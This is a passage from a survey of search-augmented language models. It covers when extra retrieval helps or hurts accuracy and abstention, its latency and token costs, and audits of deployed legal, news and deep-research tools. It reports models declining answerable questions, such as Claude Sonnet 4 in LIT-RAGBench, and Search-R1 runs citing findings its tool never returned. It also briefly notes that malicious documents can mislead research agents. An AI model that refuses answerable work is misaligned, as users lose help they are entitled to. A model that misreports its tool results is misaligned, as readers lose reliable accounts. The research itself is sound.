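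TPC more than quadrupled even though the searches corrected an answer. Xie and colleagues treat a higher TPC as a sign of over-searching, but it can also rise when searching helps, so it is more informative alongside accuracy. For o4-mini, TPC was 722 with no search, 4,661 with a cap of three searches and 9,120 with a cap of nineteen, so the later searches nearly doubled TPC with no benefit. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492, while overall correctness slipped from 60.4% to 60.0%.

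The charge of 500 tokens per search is probably too low. Xie and colleagues derive it from prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. Using that figure would make searching look much worse.

On questions that six models got right, the models averaged 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70% more than needed, but only a quarter of a search per question.

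### What prompts and planted documents achieved

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies that need no training, again on six models:

| Change | Answer accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 |
| Tell the model that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9 | 60.2 |
| Add worked examples of abstaining | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| Have the model judge first whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 |
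| Add ten documents per question explaining why the answer is unavailable | 70.9 | 53.8 |

Each prompt change raised abstention above the 52.5% that the same models reached without search. Answer accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points on average, though Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.5 points with the plain instruction and GPT-4o-mini lost 6.1 with the preliminary check. The worked examples probably inflate the second method's results, since they include questions about a future president, the capital of the moon and the weather in an unspecified place, which match the three categories in the test. Still, the plain instruction alone raised abstention by ten points. The planted documents had little effect, and Xie and colleagues suspect that they ranked too low in the results or that ordinary passages outnumbered them.

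Telling a model to abstain works less well when the retrieved text is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the right one. The instruction to abstain helped when evidence was missing but not when it had been altered. The test is demanding because a model can detect such a swap only if it already knows the answer.

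### When one hop has no answer

A multi-hop question can fail at a single step. For example, "Which river flows through the birthplace of the second husband of the author of *Frankenstein*?" fails at the second hop because the author, Mary Shelley, never remarried, but the later hops still look searchable.

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, a different team, built 889 questions of two to five steps with an unanswerable step at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Ten models from 2026 answered them from memory and then with up to eight searches, without any instruction about abstaining. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason. These are the results for five of the models, in percent of all questions:

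| Model | Correct refusals, no search | Correct refusals, search | False answers, no search | False answers, search | Searches ran out, no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 68.8 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 47.4 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6 | 17.0 | 64.2 | 35.1 | 47.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 74.6 | 35.5 | 50.4 |

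Search lowered the rate of correct refusals in nine of the ten models, but it raised the rate of false answers in only two, and by at most 3.9 points. In six models, the rate of false answers fell by 19 to 40 points because the models ran out of searches on 34% to 55% of the questions and never replied. These runs waste the user's time but don't mislead anyone. The researchers didn't ask for a final answer when the searches ran out, and a product that did would probably get some false answers. They also turned off the models' thinking modes, which may have lowered all the scores.

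Every model did best when the unanswerable step came last. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly refused 27.1% of those questions, compared with 5.2% when the unanswerable step was in the middle. When a middle step is unanswerable, the model still has plausible later steps to pursue, much as it does after finding a wrong bridge entity.

### When the retrieved text falls short

A question that has an answer becomes unanswerable in practice if the search misses the evidence. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The supported answer doesn't have to be right, so a system can apply the test without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency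 on 93% of 115 test questions.

On those 115 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3.2% wrongly when the text was sufficient and 36.5% when it wasn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of wrong answers rose from 14.3% to 40.4%, and GPT-4o's only from 12.7% to 15.4%. All three abstained on at least half of the 52 questions with insufficient text. With so few questions, a single answer changes a model's rate by about two percentage points.

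Joren and colleagues also report that models abstained less with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, since that is where Gemini declined every question without retrieval. A model without search is right to decline such questions, and the retrieved text was sufficient to answer about 77% of them, so much of this drop was desirable.

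Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, often from memory or by supplying the one hop that the text lacked. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and abstained when the combined score was low. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

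### Answering when the search finds nothing

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested newer models on a 21-million-passage index from which they had deleted every passage that could answer a question. The search tool still returned its top-ranked passages, as retrievers do. On 300 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer 84.3% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on 2.0%, answered 41.3% correctly from memory and got 49.7% wrong. Across the models, 65% of the false answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

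When the search tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results, abstention by Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 kept answering from memory despite the message, although an instruction in the system prompt raised their abstention to 17.3%. Search-R1 abstained less than 1% of the time, and 72% of its wrong runs included a reported finding that the tool had never returned.

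The message works only if the tool can detect that its search has failed, and here the researchers supplied that information. A detector based on BM25 scores, which needs little compute, flagged 37% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions. A stricter one using a language model flagged 71% but also blocked 34% of the answerable ones.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a similar deletion in BrowseComp-Plus and compares the results with those from models that couldn't search. Across six open-weight models, at least one of four attempts was right on 26.1% of the questions without tools, but on only 6.2% when the models could search an index with the evidence removed. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

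This is some of the strongest evidence that a fruitless search can be worse than not searching. But an agent scores zero whether it gives up or gives a false answer, so part of the drop may be sensible abstention. The researchers argue that a good agent should keep a plausible answer when the search finds no support for it, but under the definition of hallucination used here, it should withhold that answer. Which is better depends on how reliable the model's memory is, and in the test with Opus 5.5, fewer than half of its answers from memory were right.

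### Training that never rewards abstaining

Search-R1's training rewards only correct answers, so a model that abstains gets no more reward than one that guesses wrong. In *EchoSpec* (2026), 100 steps or fewer of this training cut how often Qwen2.5-7B abstained on questions with deleted evidence from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a reward for abstaining. A fixed reward failed when they trained from scratch, because just 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of the questions. They instead set the reward at $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, and adjusted it during training if the model abstained too often or too rarely. Answering has an average reward of p, so with γ = 1, abstaining has the higher reward whenever p is below one half. With γ = 0.2, this is true only when p is below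 about one quarter, which discourages the model from giving up early.

On three multi-hop benchmarks, the best setting reduced correct answers from 55.2% to 52.9% and wrong answers from about 44% to 28%, which is a good tradeoff for most uses. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports less encouraging results: three other models trained to abstain did so more often only by attempting fewer questions.

### Fewer false answers on answerable questions

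For answerable questions, the evidence mostly favors retrieval. IRCoT, for example, produced fewer reasoning chains with false facts. Joren and colleagues tested Mistral 7B with and without a single retrieval, and retrieval cut wrong answers on HotpotQA from 60.4% to 44.2%. On MuSiQue, abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8% with retrieval, but wrong answers also fell, from 63.6% to 59.4%, and correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%. Showing that retrieval increases hallucination therefore requires counting wrong answers, not just abstentions.

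*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that web results helped five Qwen3 models detect and correct false statements, and that the models were uncertain less often. The stronger models improved only slightly.

Retrieval can also make a model abstain too much. In *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, two Qwen models scored 0.18 and 0.21 lower with five retrieved abstracts than with none, because they declined questions whenever the abstracts lacked the requested value. The developers addressed this by letting the model search repeatedly and check what it found. Models sometimes decline even when they have the evidence. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 did so on about 26% of such questions, the highest rate of any model tested.

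## Measured latency and cost

Even a search that leaves the answer unchanged takes time and uses tokens. On multi-hop questions, one study found that repeated searching takes 1.6 times as long as a single retrieval, and another found 16 to 22 times as long. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies started from very different systems.

### What one search step costs

A search step has four parts: the model writes a thought and a query, the retriever searches, the model reads the enlarged prompt, and the model writes the next step. Reading is much faster than writing. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. It writes tokens one at a time, a stage called decoding, because each token depends on the ones before it. The total time is roughly

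$$T = \frac{O}{v_{\text{out}}} + \frac{I}{v_{\text{in}}} + nS,$$

where O is the number of tokens the model writes, I the number it reads, $v_{\text{out}}$ and $v_{\text{in}}$ the speeds of writing and reading, n the number of searches and S the time each search takes.

The number of tokens read, I, grows fastest. Suppose the system searches on the question first, and every passage then stays in the prompt. Let q be the length of the question and instructions, p the passage tokens that each search adds, and o the tokens the model writes at each step. The i-th model call reads q + ip + (i − 1)o tokens, so n calls read

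$$I = nq + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,p + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,o.$$

If four searches each return five 200-token passages, p is 1,000. With q at 100 and o at 50, the four calls process 1,100, 2,150, 3,200 and 4,250 input tokens, or 10,700 in total.

Most of that is rereading. The model's computation for a token doesn't change when more text follows it, so a server can store the result and reuse it. This store is the KV cache, named after the key and value vectors that attention heads use. With the cache, the model processes each passage only once and reads q + np tokens in total:

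| Searches | Tokens read without reuse | Tokens read with the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 10,700 | 4,100 |
| 20 | 221,500 | 20,100 |

The cache covers only the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so masking an old search result with a placeholder forces the server to recompute everything after it. An agent that masks one more result at every turn therefore loses part of its cache each time, while one that clears its record only when the prompt reaches 32,000 tokens rarely does.

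### Timing a reasoning model on MuSiQue

Guo and colleagues timed their adaptive method and competing methods on MuSiQue, using the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on eight A100 GPUs. The fourth column is the extra time compared with no retrieval, divided by the number of searches.

| Method | Searches | Total time (s) | Added time per search (s) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 12.4 | – | 8,432 |
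| Single retrieval | 1.0 | 13.2 | 0.80 | 9,156 |
| Adaptive method | 1.8 | 14.1 | 0.94 | 9,489 |
| IRCoT | 3.4 | 18.7 | 1.85 | 11,284 |
| Retrieval at every reasoning step | 4.2 | 21.2 | 2.10 | 12,847 |

Retrieval at every step took 71% longer than no retrieval, 61% longer than single retrieval and 50% longer than the adaptive method, which was also the most accurate of the five methods. The adaptive method took only 0.9 seconds longer than single retrieval. Guo and colleagues report that it adds 0.66 seconds per search, 3.2 times less than retrieval at every step, but their totals imply 0.94 seconds, or about 2.2 times less.

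Searches account for little of the 8.8 seconds that retrieval at every step added. One search took 0.17 seconds on average, so 4.2 searches took about 0.7 seconds. The model also wrote 4,415 more tokens than it did without retrieval, presumably because it discussed each new set of passages. At its speed without retrieval, about 680 tokens a second, the extra writing would take 6.5 seconds. That leaves about 1.6 seconds for reading the passages and everything else. This split is an estimate. The ratios between methods are probably more reliable than the times in seconds, because 680 tokens a second is surprisingly fast for a model of this size on that hardware.

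Guo and colleagues also estimate the cost per question from DeepSeek-R1's price of $2.19 per million output tokens. They leave out input tokens because their price depends on how each provider charges for cached text. The estimates are 1.8 cents without retrieval, 2.0 with one retrieval, 2.1 for the adaptive method and 2.5 for IRCoT. At the same price, retrieval at every step would cost 2.8 cents.

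Input tokens can cost nearly as much as output tokens. At each search, the system pauses the model and feeds it the whole chain of reasoning again along with the new passages. If the 4.2 pauses are evenly spaced, each search returns five passages of 256 tokens (the maximum), and the server reuses no earlier computation, the model processes about 41,000 input tokens. At $0.55 per million, they would add 2.3 cents.

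### Why Search-R1 looks so much slower

Zheng and Worring (2026), in *LatentRAG*, timed the 7B Search-R1 agent against the same size of model with a single retrieval. Both searched 21 million Wikipedia passages on one H100 GPU, and the agent could search up to four times. On the four multi-hop benchmarks, the agent took 16 to 22 times as long. These are the average times per question on MuSiQue, in milliseconds:

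| Stage | Single retrieval | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 49 | 130 |
| Writing thoughts | – | 5,105 |
| Writing queries | – | 1,112 |
| Searching | 91 | 290 |
| Writing the answer | 283 | 210 |
| Total | 422 | 6,846 |

The agent spent 91% of its time writing thoughts and queries and 4% searching. Across all seven benchmarks tested, Search-R1 read about 1,325 tokens per question and wrote 169, yet writing took 47 times as long as reading, or over 300 times as long per token.

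The added delay was similar in both studies. In Zheng and Worring's study, Search-R1 took 6.4 seconds longer than a single-retrieval model on MuSiQue, and in the test by Guo and colleagues, retrieval at every step added 8.0 seconds. The relative slowdown was much smaller for Guo and colleagues because their reasoning model wrote thousands of tokens even without searching, which already took 13.2 seconds. Zheng and Worring's single-retrieval model wrote a short answer with no reasoning in 0.4 seconds.

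Latency also depends on the software. Zheng and Worring ran one question at a time in a standard research library. When they served Search-R1 with vLLM, which is designed for fast serving, its average time over the seven benchmarks fell from 5,372 to 1,506 milliseconds. That is still over four times the 359 milliseconds that single retrieval took on the slower software. The ratio would probably be higher if both ran on vLLM, since single retrieval should speed up too.

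The extra time improved the answers. Search-R1 scored 19.6% exact match on MuSiQue, compared with 5.0% for single retrieval. Part of that gap comes from Search-R1's training, which taught it to use search results and to give the short answers that score well on exact match.

### An agent against a better fixed pipeline

A single retrieval followed by an answer is a weak baseline, because a company could improve that pipeline without using an agent. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a fixed pipeline that rewrites the question, searches once, reorders the results with a small ranking model and then answers. It measured time and tokens on questions from a finance dataset and an English grammar forum, with five models from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen3-32B.

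They report that the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the fixed pipeline and 1.9 times as many output tokens, and took 1.5 times as long. The averages in their detailed results are slightly lower, at about 3.2, 1.8 and 1.4. The fixed pipeline calls the model twice, once to rewrite the question and once to answer, which helps explain why the agent's extra time is much smaller here than in the Search-R1 test.

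Repeated searching explains little of the increase. In a separate test of retrieval quality, the agent searched again only 10% of the time, and 53% of the documents were the same as before. The extra tokens probably come mainly from the calls in which the model decides what to do next, since each includes the results so far. The agent never took more than three turns, and Ferrazzi and colleagues note that longer runs would use more tokens.

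The figures also show that time depends more on tokens written than on tokens read. On the finance questions, the GPT-4.1 nano agent read 2.2 times as many tokens as the fixed pipeline but wrote 25% fewer, and took only 13% longer. The Qwen3-0.6B agent read 2.9 times as many tokens as the fixed pipeline and wrote 4.1 times as many, and took 2.7 times as long.

The agent cost more but did not always retrieve better documents. It found more relevant documents than a pipeline that always rewrote the question, with an average ranking score of 55.6 against 52.8 on a 100-point scale. But when the pipeline also reordered its results, the agent scored lower, at 43.9 against 49.5. The ranking model took at most 2% of the pipeline's time, so reordering one set of results was a faster way to improve retrieval than letting the agent search again.

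### Does the model or the retriever cause the delay?

In the fixed pipeline, Ferrazzi and colleagues found that model calls took nearly all the time and retrieval took 0% to 5%, which agrees with the Search-R1 timings. Jiang, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *RAGO*, a study of how to serve RAG systems in data centers, reached a different conclusion. In their simulations, retrieval can take over 80% of the time. The studies measured different things at very different scales:

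| Study | Size of the index | What the share refers to | Retrieval's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Worring | 21 million passages | One user's wait, 7B agent | 4% |
| Ferrazzi and colleagues | 40,000 to 58,000 documents | One user's wait, fixed pipeline | 0–5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 64 billion passages | Machine time, 8B model, one retrieval | 31–86% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,000 to 100,000 passages from one long document | Machine time, 70B model | Under 1% |

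The third row covers machine time, which is the time each part takes multiplied by the hardware it occupies. Each search in that simulation scans 0.1% of the 64 billion vectors, or about 6.1 gigabytes at 96 bytes per vector. A processor core scans 18 gigabytes a second, so a search uses about a third of a second of core time. Spread over 32 servers, the search takes roughly 10 milliseconds, the same delay that Jiang and colleagues give. The user would hardly notice that delay, but the operator needs at least 16 servers to hold the index in memory, and each search uses part of their capacity.

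Both findings can be right. A user querying an index of ordinary size waits mostly for the model to write, while retrieval can limit how many questions a system handles when it pairs a small model with a gigantic index. With the 8B model, each doubling of the number of queries per question nearly halved the questions served per chip. With a 405B model, the language model was the main bottleneck even on the gigantic index.

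Retrieval's share also falls as prompts and answers get longer. It was 86% when the prompt and answer were 128 tokens each, and 31% with a 2,048-token prompt and a 512-token answer. Search agents read and write far more than 128 tokens, so retrieval's share is probably closer to 31% for them, unless they search often enough to offset the extra tokens.

Repeated retrieval can also delay answers even when the searches themselves are fast. A server usually writes many answers at once, and it can search more efficiently by sending queries in groups. An answer that needs a search then has to wait until enough others need one. To isolate this effect, Jiang and colleagues simulated searches that took no time. When the server was writing 64 answers and waited for 64 queries before searching, each answer took 2.77 times as long as it would without retrieval. When it waited for only 16, each took 1.14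 times as long. An operator may therefore mistake a delay caused by grouping for a slow retriever.

None of these studies timed a live web search, which adds network delays and often a fee for each query.

### When paying for more searches is worthwhile

The best evidence that using more tokens can be worthwhile comes from *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Microsoft system for searching company documents. The model can search, look for a phrase within a document, open a document, and summarize its findings when its prompt gets too long. On BRIGHT, a public benchmark of difficult questions from Stack Exchange forums, the agent used an average of 52,300 tokens per question, 2.6 times the 20,400 used by a single search with the same search engine. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent ranked a correct document first on 49.6% of the questions, 5.9 times the single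 search's 8.4%.

The agent used about 105,000 tokens for each correct document it found, while the single search used about 243,000. These figures are tokens divided by successes, a measure similar to tokens per correct answer.

The single search is a weak baseline, though. Suresh and colleagues say their company search engine gives up some quality for speed and scale. The best embedding retriever they tested, with no agent, ranked a right document first on 27.8% of the questions, and the agent's rate was 1.8 times that. If a system using that retriever also needed 20,400 tokens per question, it would use about 73,000 tokens per right document, less than the agent. An organization with a poor search engine may get more for its money by improving the engine before adding more searches.

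The agent used 114,800 tokens per question on FinanceBench, 7.8 times as many as a single search. The benchmark has 150 questions about company filings that average about 140 pages. With GPT-5 mini, the agent answered 92% correctly. The same model scored 94% when given the right pages, and a traditional RAG pipeline scored 24%.

These results support running several searches, but not searching on a fixed schedule. On BRIGHT with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent decided when to stop and made about 4.5 tool calls per question, of which only 2.5 were searches.

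### Reducing the cost of each search

Caching is the simplest saving because it leaves the answer unchanged. In Guo and colleagues' system, reusing the KV cache let the model start writing 2.1 times sooner after a retrieval. This works when the developer runs the model, but behind a commercial interface the saving depends on what the provider stores and charges for. The cache also takes up memory, which Guo and colleagues found prohibitive for reasoning chains longer than 30,000 tokens.

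Sending several queries at once reduces the number of model calls. In the Microsoft system, the model can put up to five queries into one search. When the researchers allowed only one, GPT-5 mini's average rose from 4.79 to 6.79 tool calls per question, so parallel queries cut calls by 29%. A correct document ranked first for about the same share of questions, 43.5% with parallel queries and 44.8% without.

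Parallel queries help less when one hop depends on another, as in the *Frankenstein* question. They also don't reduce the load on the index, since the retriever still runs every query.

Speculative retrieval tries to get around the dependence between hops. After the first search, the system of Guo and colleagues predicts the next query from the names in the retrieved passages and runs it while the model is still reasoning. The prediction matched the query the system eventually needed 37% of the time, and the results were then ready at once. A match saves only the 0.17 seconds that the search takes, because the model still has to read the passages and write about them. The average saving is therefore about 0.06 seconds per search, though it would be larger with a slower retriever. Guo and colleagues call speculation the largest part of their saving because they assume that a match removes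 the full 2.10 seconds that a search otherwise adds. Wrong guesses also add searches that the index has to run.

Since most of the time goes into generating text, the larger savings come from generating less of it. Zheng and Worring's LatentRAG replaces the agent's written thoughts and queries with a short, fixed set of internal vectors. The model computes each set in one pass instead of token by token, and the retriever searches with the vectors directly. Trained on Search-R1's runs, LatentRAG took 593 milliseconds per question, 89% less than Search-R1 on the same software and 61% less than Search-R1 on vLLM. Its average exact match was slightly higher, 43.5% against 42.5%. But people can't read the agent's thoughts or queries unless the vectors are turned back into text, which raises the time to 1,970 milliseconds, more than Search-R1 takes on vLLM.

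Zheng and Worring also tried speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It made Search-R1 slower because the large model rejected too many of the drafts. The average time on vLLM rose from 1,506 milliseconds to 1,738 with the best draft model and to 4,546 with the worst setting.

Skipping a search saves more than applying any of these techniques to it, because the system avoids the query, the reading and the extra writing. In the MuSiQue test, each search added 2.1 seconds in the system that searched at every step. The adaptive method's uncertainty checks add 8% to the model's running time, or about one second per question in this test. Preventing one such search saves more time than the checks take, but on questions that need no search, the checks only add to the wait.

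## Evidence from deployed systems

Detecting over-searching in a live product requires knowing how many searches went into each answer and whether the answer was right. The published evidence doesn't include both. The best log of agents' searches contains no answers, and the main audits of commercial products include graded answers but not search counts. None of this work compares retrieval at every step with a single retrieval or with better-timed searches, and only the audit of legal tools includes a no-retrieval comparison.

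### Fourteen million searches without answers

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. The service searches fixed snapshots of the web, so they could rerun the logged queries and see what the agents had received. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, adding a query to an existing session if it came from the same address within ten minutes of the session's last query and a classifier judged that it continued the same task.

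Nearly half of the sessions (48%) had a single query, and 90% of the rest had ten or fewer. In a sample of sessions with two to ten queries, a language model labeled how each query differed from the one before. Overlap is the number of documents that both queries returned divided by the number that either returned.

| Change from the previous query | Share of steps | Overlap in results |
|---|---|---|
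| Near-duplicate | 32.2% | 78.2% |
| Narrower | 21.8% | 22.6% |
| Broader | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Different aspect of the topic | 37.1% | 7.4% |

One agent searched for "Handi-Snacks parent company" and then for "Who owns Handi-Snacks". If each search returns five documents, a 78% overlap means that a near-duplicate query typically returns more than four of the same five.

Near-duplicates made up 33.7% of the steps in fact-seeking sessions and 42.7% by the ninth step. Part of that rise may occur because agents that found their answer early had already stopped. Near-duplicates made up 18.2% of the steps in sessions labeled as reasoning, the category that includes multi-hop questions. This doesn't show that multi-hop searches are less repetitive, because an agent that splits a multi-hop question into simple lookups can produce a session that looks like fact-seeking.

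The log records when the queries stopped but not why. An agent that answered, one that gave up and one that hit a limit all look the same in the log. Ning and colleagues call repeated queries a possible sign of a stalled search, but note that they could also be deliberate checking.

It is also unclear who made these searches. The requests came from 558 addresses, an average of about 26,000 each. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026), which reuses the log, filtered it for patterns of ordinary use and kept 87 clients and 9,771 requests, less than 0.1% of the total. Ning and colleagues found that under 0.4% of a large sample resembled questions from four agent benchmarks, but they didn't check HotpotQA or the other sets that developers use to train search agents. Training runs many attempts at the same question at about the same time. If those attempts came from one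 address, the grouping method could merge them into one session and count them as repetition. The 32% could therefore overstate how often one agent repeats itself.

### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial tools that search a legal database and write an answer with citations. They gave the same 202 preregistered questions to each tool and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. A second person graded a sample of the answers and agreed with the original labels on 85% of them.

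They also compared each hallucination with the list of documents that the tool had retrieved, and assigned likely causes. One answer can have several.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete or refused | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinations:* | | | |
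| Relevant source missing | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Legal research tools have shown all three kinds of source failure. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term, instead of the right source. When asked about a bankruptcy deadline, it cited a real case that didn't apply because it was about deadlines in tax court. Westlaw's tool found the right case about the online game *Second Life* but presented the defendant's announcement as the court's ruling.

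Another search could have helped with the first kind of error but probably not with the last. This difference resembles the one between retrieval and utilization gaps in search agents. But Magesh and colleagues couldn't see which passages the tools had passed to their models, how many documents each search returned or how many searches ran. The causes they give for the errors are therefore informed guesses, and they aren't evidence about the effect of search depth.

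The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which suggests that retrieval helped. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 had instructions not to hedge, and two of the tools hallucinated less partly because they answered fewer questions. The answers that Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did give were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

Both vendors disputed the results. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Its head of Westlaw product management conceded that the products "could be more explicit about specific limitations", as TaxProf Blog reported. A LexisNexis executive objected in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers hadn't contacted the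 company, and said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. LexisNexis still promoted the study on its website, and wrote in the headline that Lexis AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product.

Both sides may be roughly right. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and say that their rate doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. But outsiders can't check an internal test, and Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool before the first results came out. The tests date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards.

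### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

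Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that Reuters asked the four companies for comment.

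These percentages are not rates of false answers, because an answer that gave no source could be marked as having a significant sourcing issue even if everything in it was true. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led it to credit that broadcaster with things found elsewhere. The graders worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were asked to use, and they may have been stricter than ordinary readers.

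The audit didn't sort errors by cause, but its examples fit the same three kinds. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a bad source, quoting a satirical Radio France segment as fact, and wrongly cited a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. Missing sources are the likelier problem with fast-moving stories. Of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Answers can also misread good sources. The German broadcaster DW reported that in the BBC's first study, almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors.

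The journalists saw only the finished answers, so the audit does not count searches or compare the same assistants with and without search. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, which fits the finding that models with search seldom abstain, but nobody measured how often they would have refused without it.

The EBU hoped to continue the audit on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026, so the audit had probably not been repeated by then. The closest 2026 tests used different designs. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. If the chatbots did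 better because they searched more, that would favor repeated retrieval, but the products differ in too many other ways to tell.

### Deep research reports

Deep research products run many searches and write a long report with citations. Among deployed systems, they are the most similar to the long-running search agents in earlier sections, but evidence on them is limited. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests them on investment research, found that 10% to 20% of their claims could not be verified from the citations.

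Two of its examples show that the figure combines different faults. One report misread a good source, stating that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, when the authority's page that it cited gives 3 November. Another correctly gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys but cited a page that the researchers couldn't find, even in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They concluded that the page had never existed, which is likely but not certain because the archive doesn't capture every page.

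*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for such reports, checks whether a claim is true separately from whether the original citation supports it, and doesn't treat a page that failed to load as contradicting the claim. Under these rules, the Ansys claim is true but badly sourced, and only the Amazon claim is false.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main risk in these reports is shifting from isolated false facts to weak or misleading links between claims and evidence. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that long searches cause the problem, because an error rate for finished reports can't separate the effect of repeated searching from that of writing a long report. Length may matter, since among the legal tools, Westlaw's had the highest hallucination rate and also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

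### What many-step runs make worse

Variation between runs is a reliability problem that is hard to see in a finished answer and grows with the number of steps. Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Their report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes some clear failures of consistency among the answers to 22 questions that they annotated by hand. A search agent has more chances to diverge, because a different first query returns different documents, which then shape the next query. Testing can hide this variation, because some benchmarks credit an agent with a task if any of several attempts succeeds, according to *SoK*, a survey of agents that retrieve (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026). An agent that is right in one run out of ten has a 65% chance of passing such a test with ten attempts.

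A right answer can also conceal a faulty step. Asked which river flows through Mary Shelley's birthplace, a model that places her birth in Oxford instead of London will still name the Thames, which flows through both cities. Scoring only the final answer would count this as a success, although the same mistake would spoil a question about the city's population. Products can hide faults too. Magesh and colleagues noticed Westlaw's tool stating rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, and suspect that a later stage removes citations to cases the database flags as bad law. If so, lawyers will find it hardest to check the claims that are most likely to be false.

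Mishra and colleagues note that operators cap the length of runs to control cost and delay, and that an agent without a cap can loop until it uses up its budget. A run that hits the cap may end without a reply, as many did in the tests on questions with an unanswerable hop.

Each additional search also adds outside text that could be wrong or malicious. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) warns that misleading documents lead research agents to false conclusions.

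### What an operator would have to log

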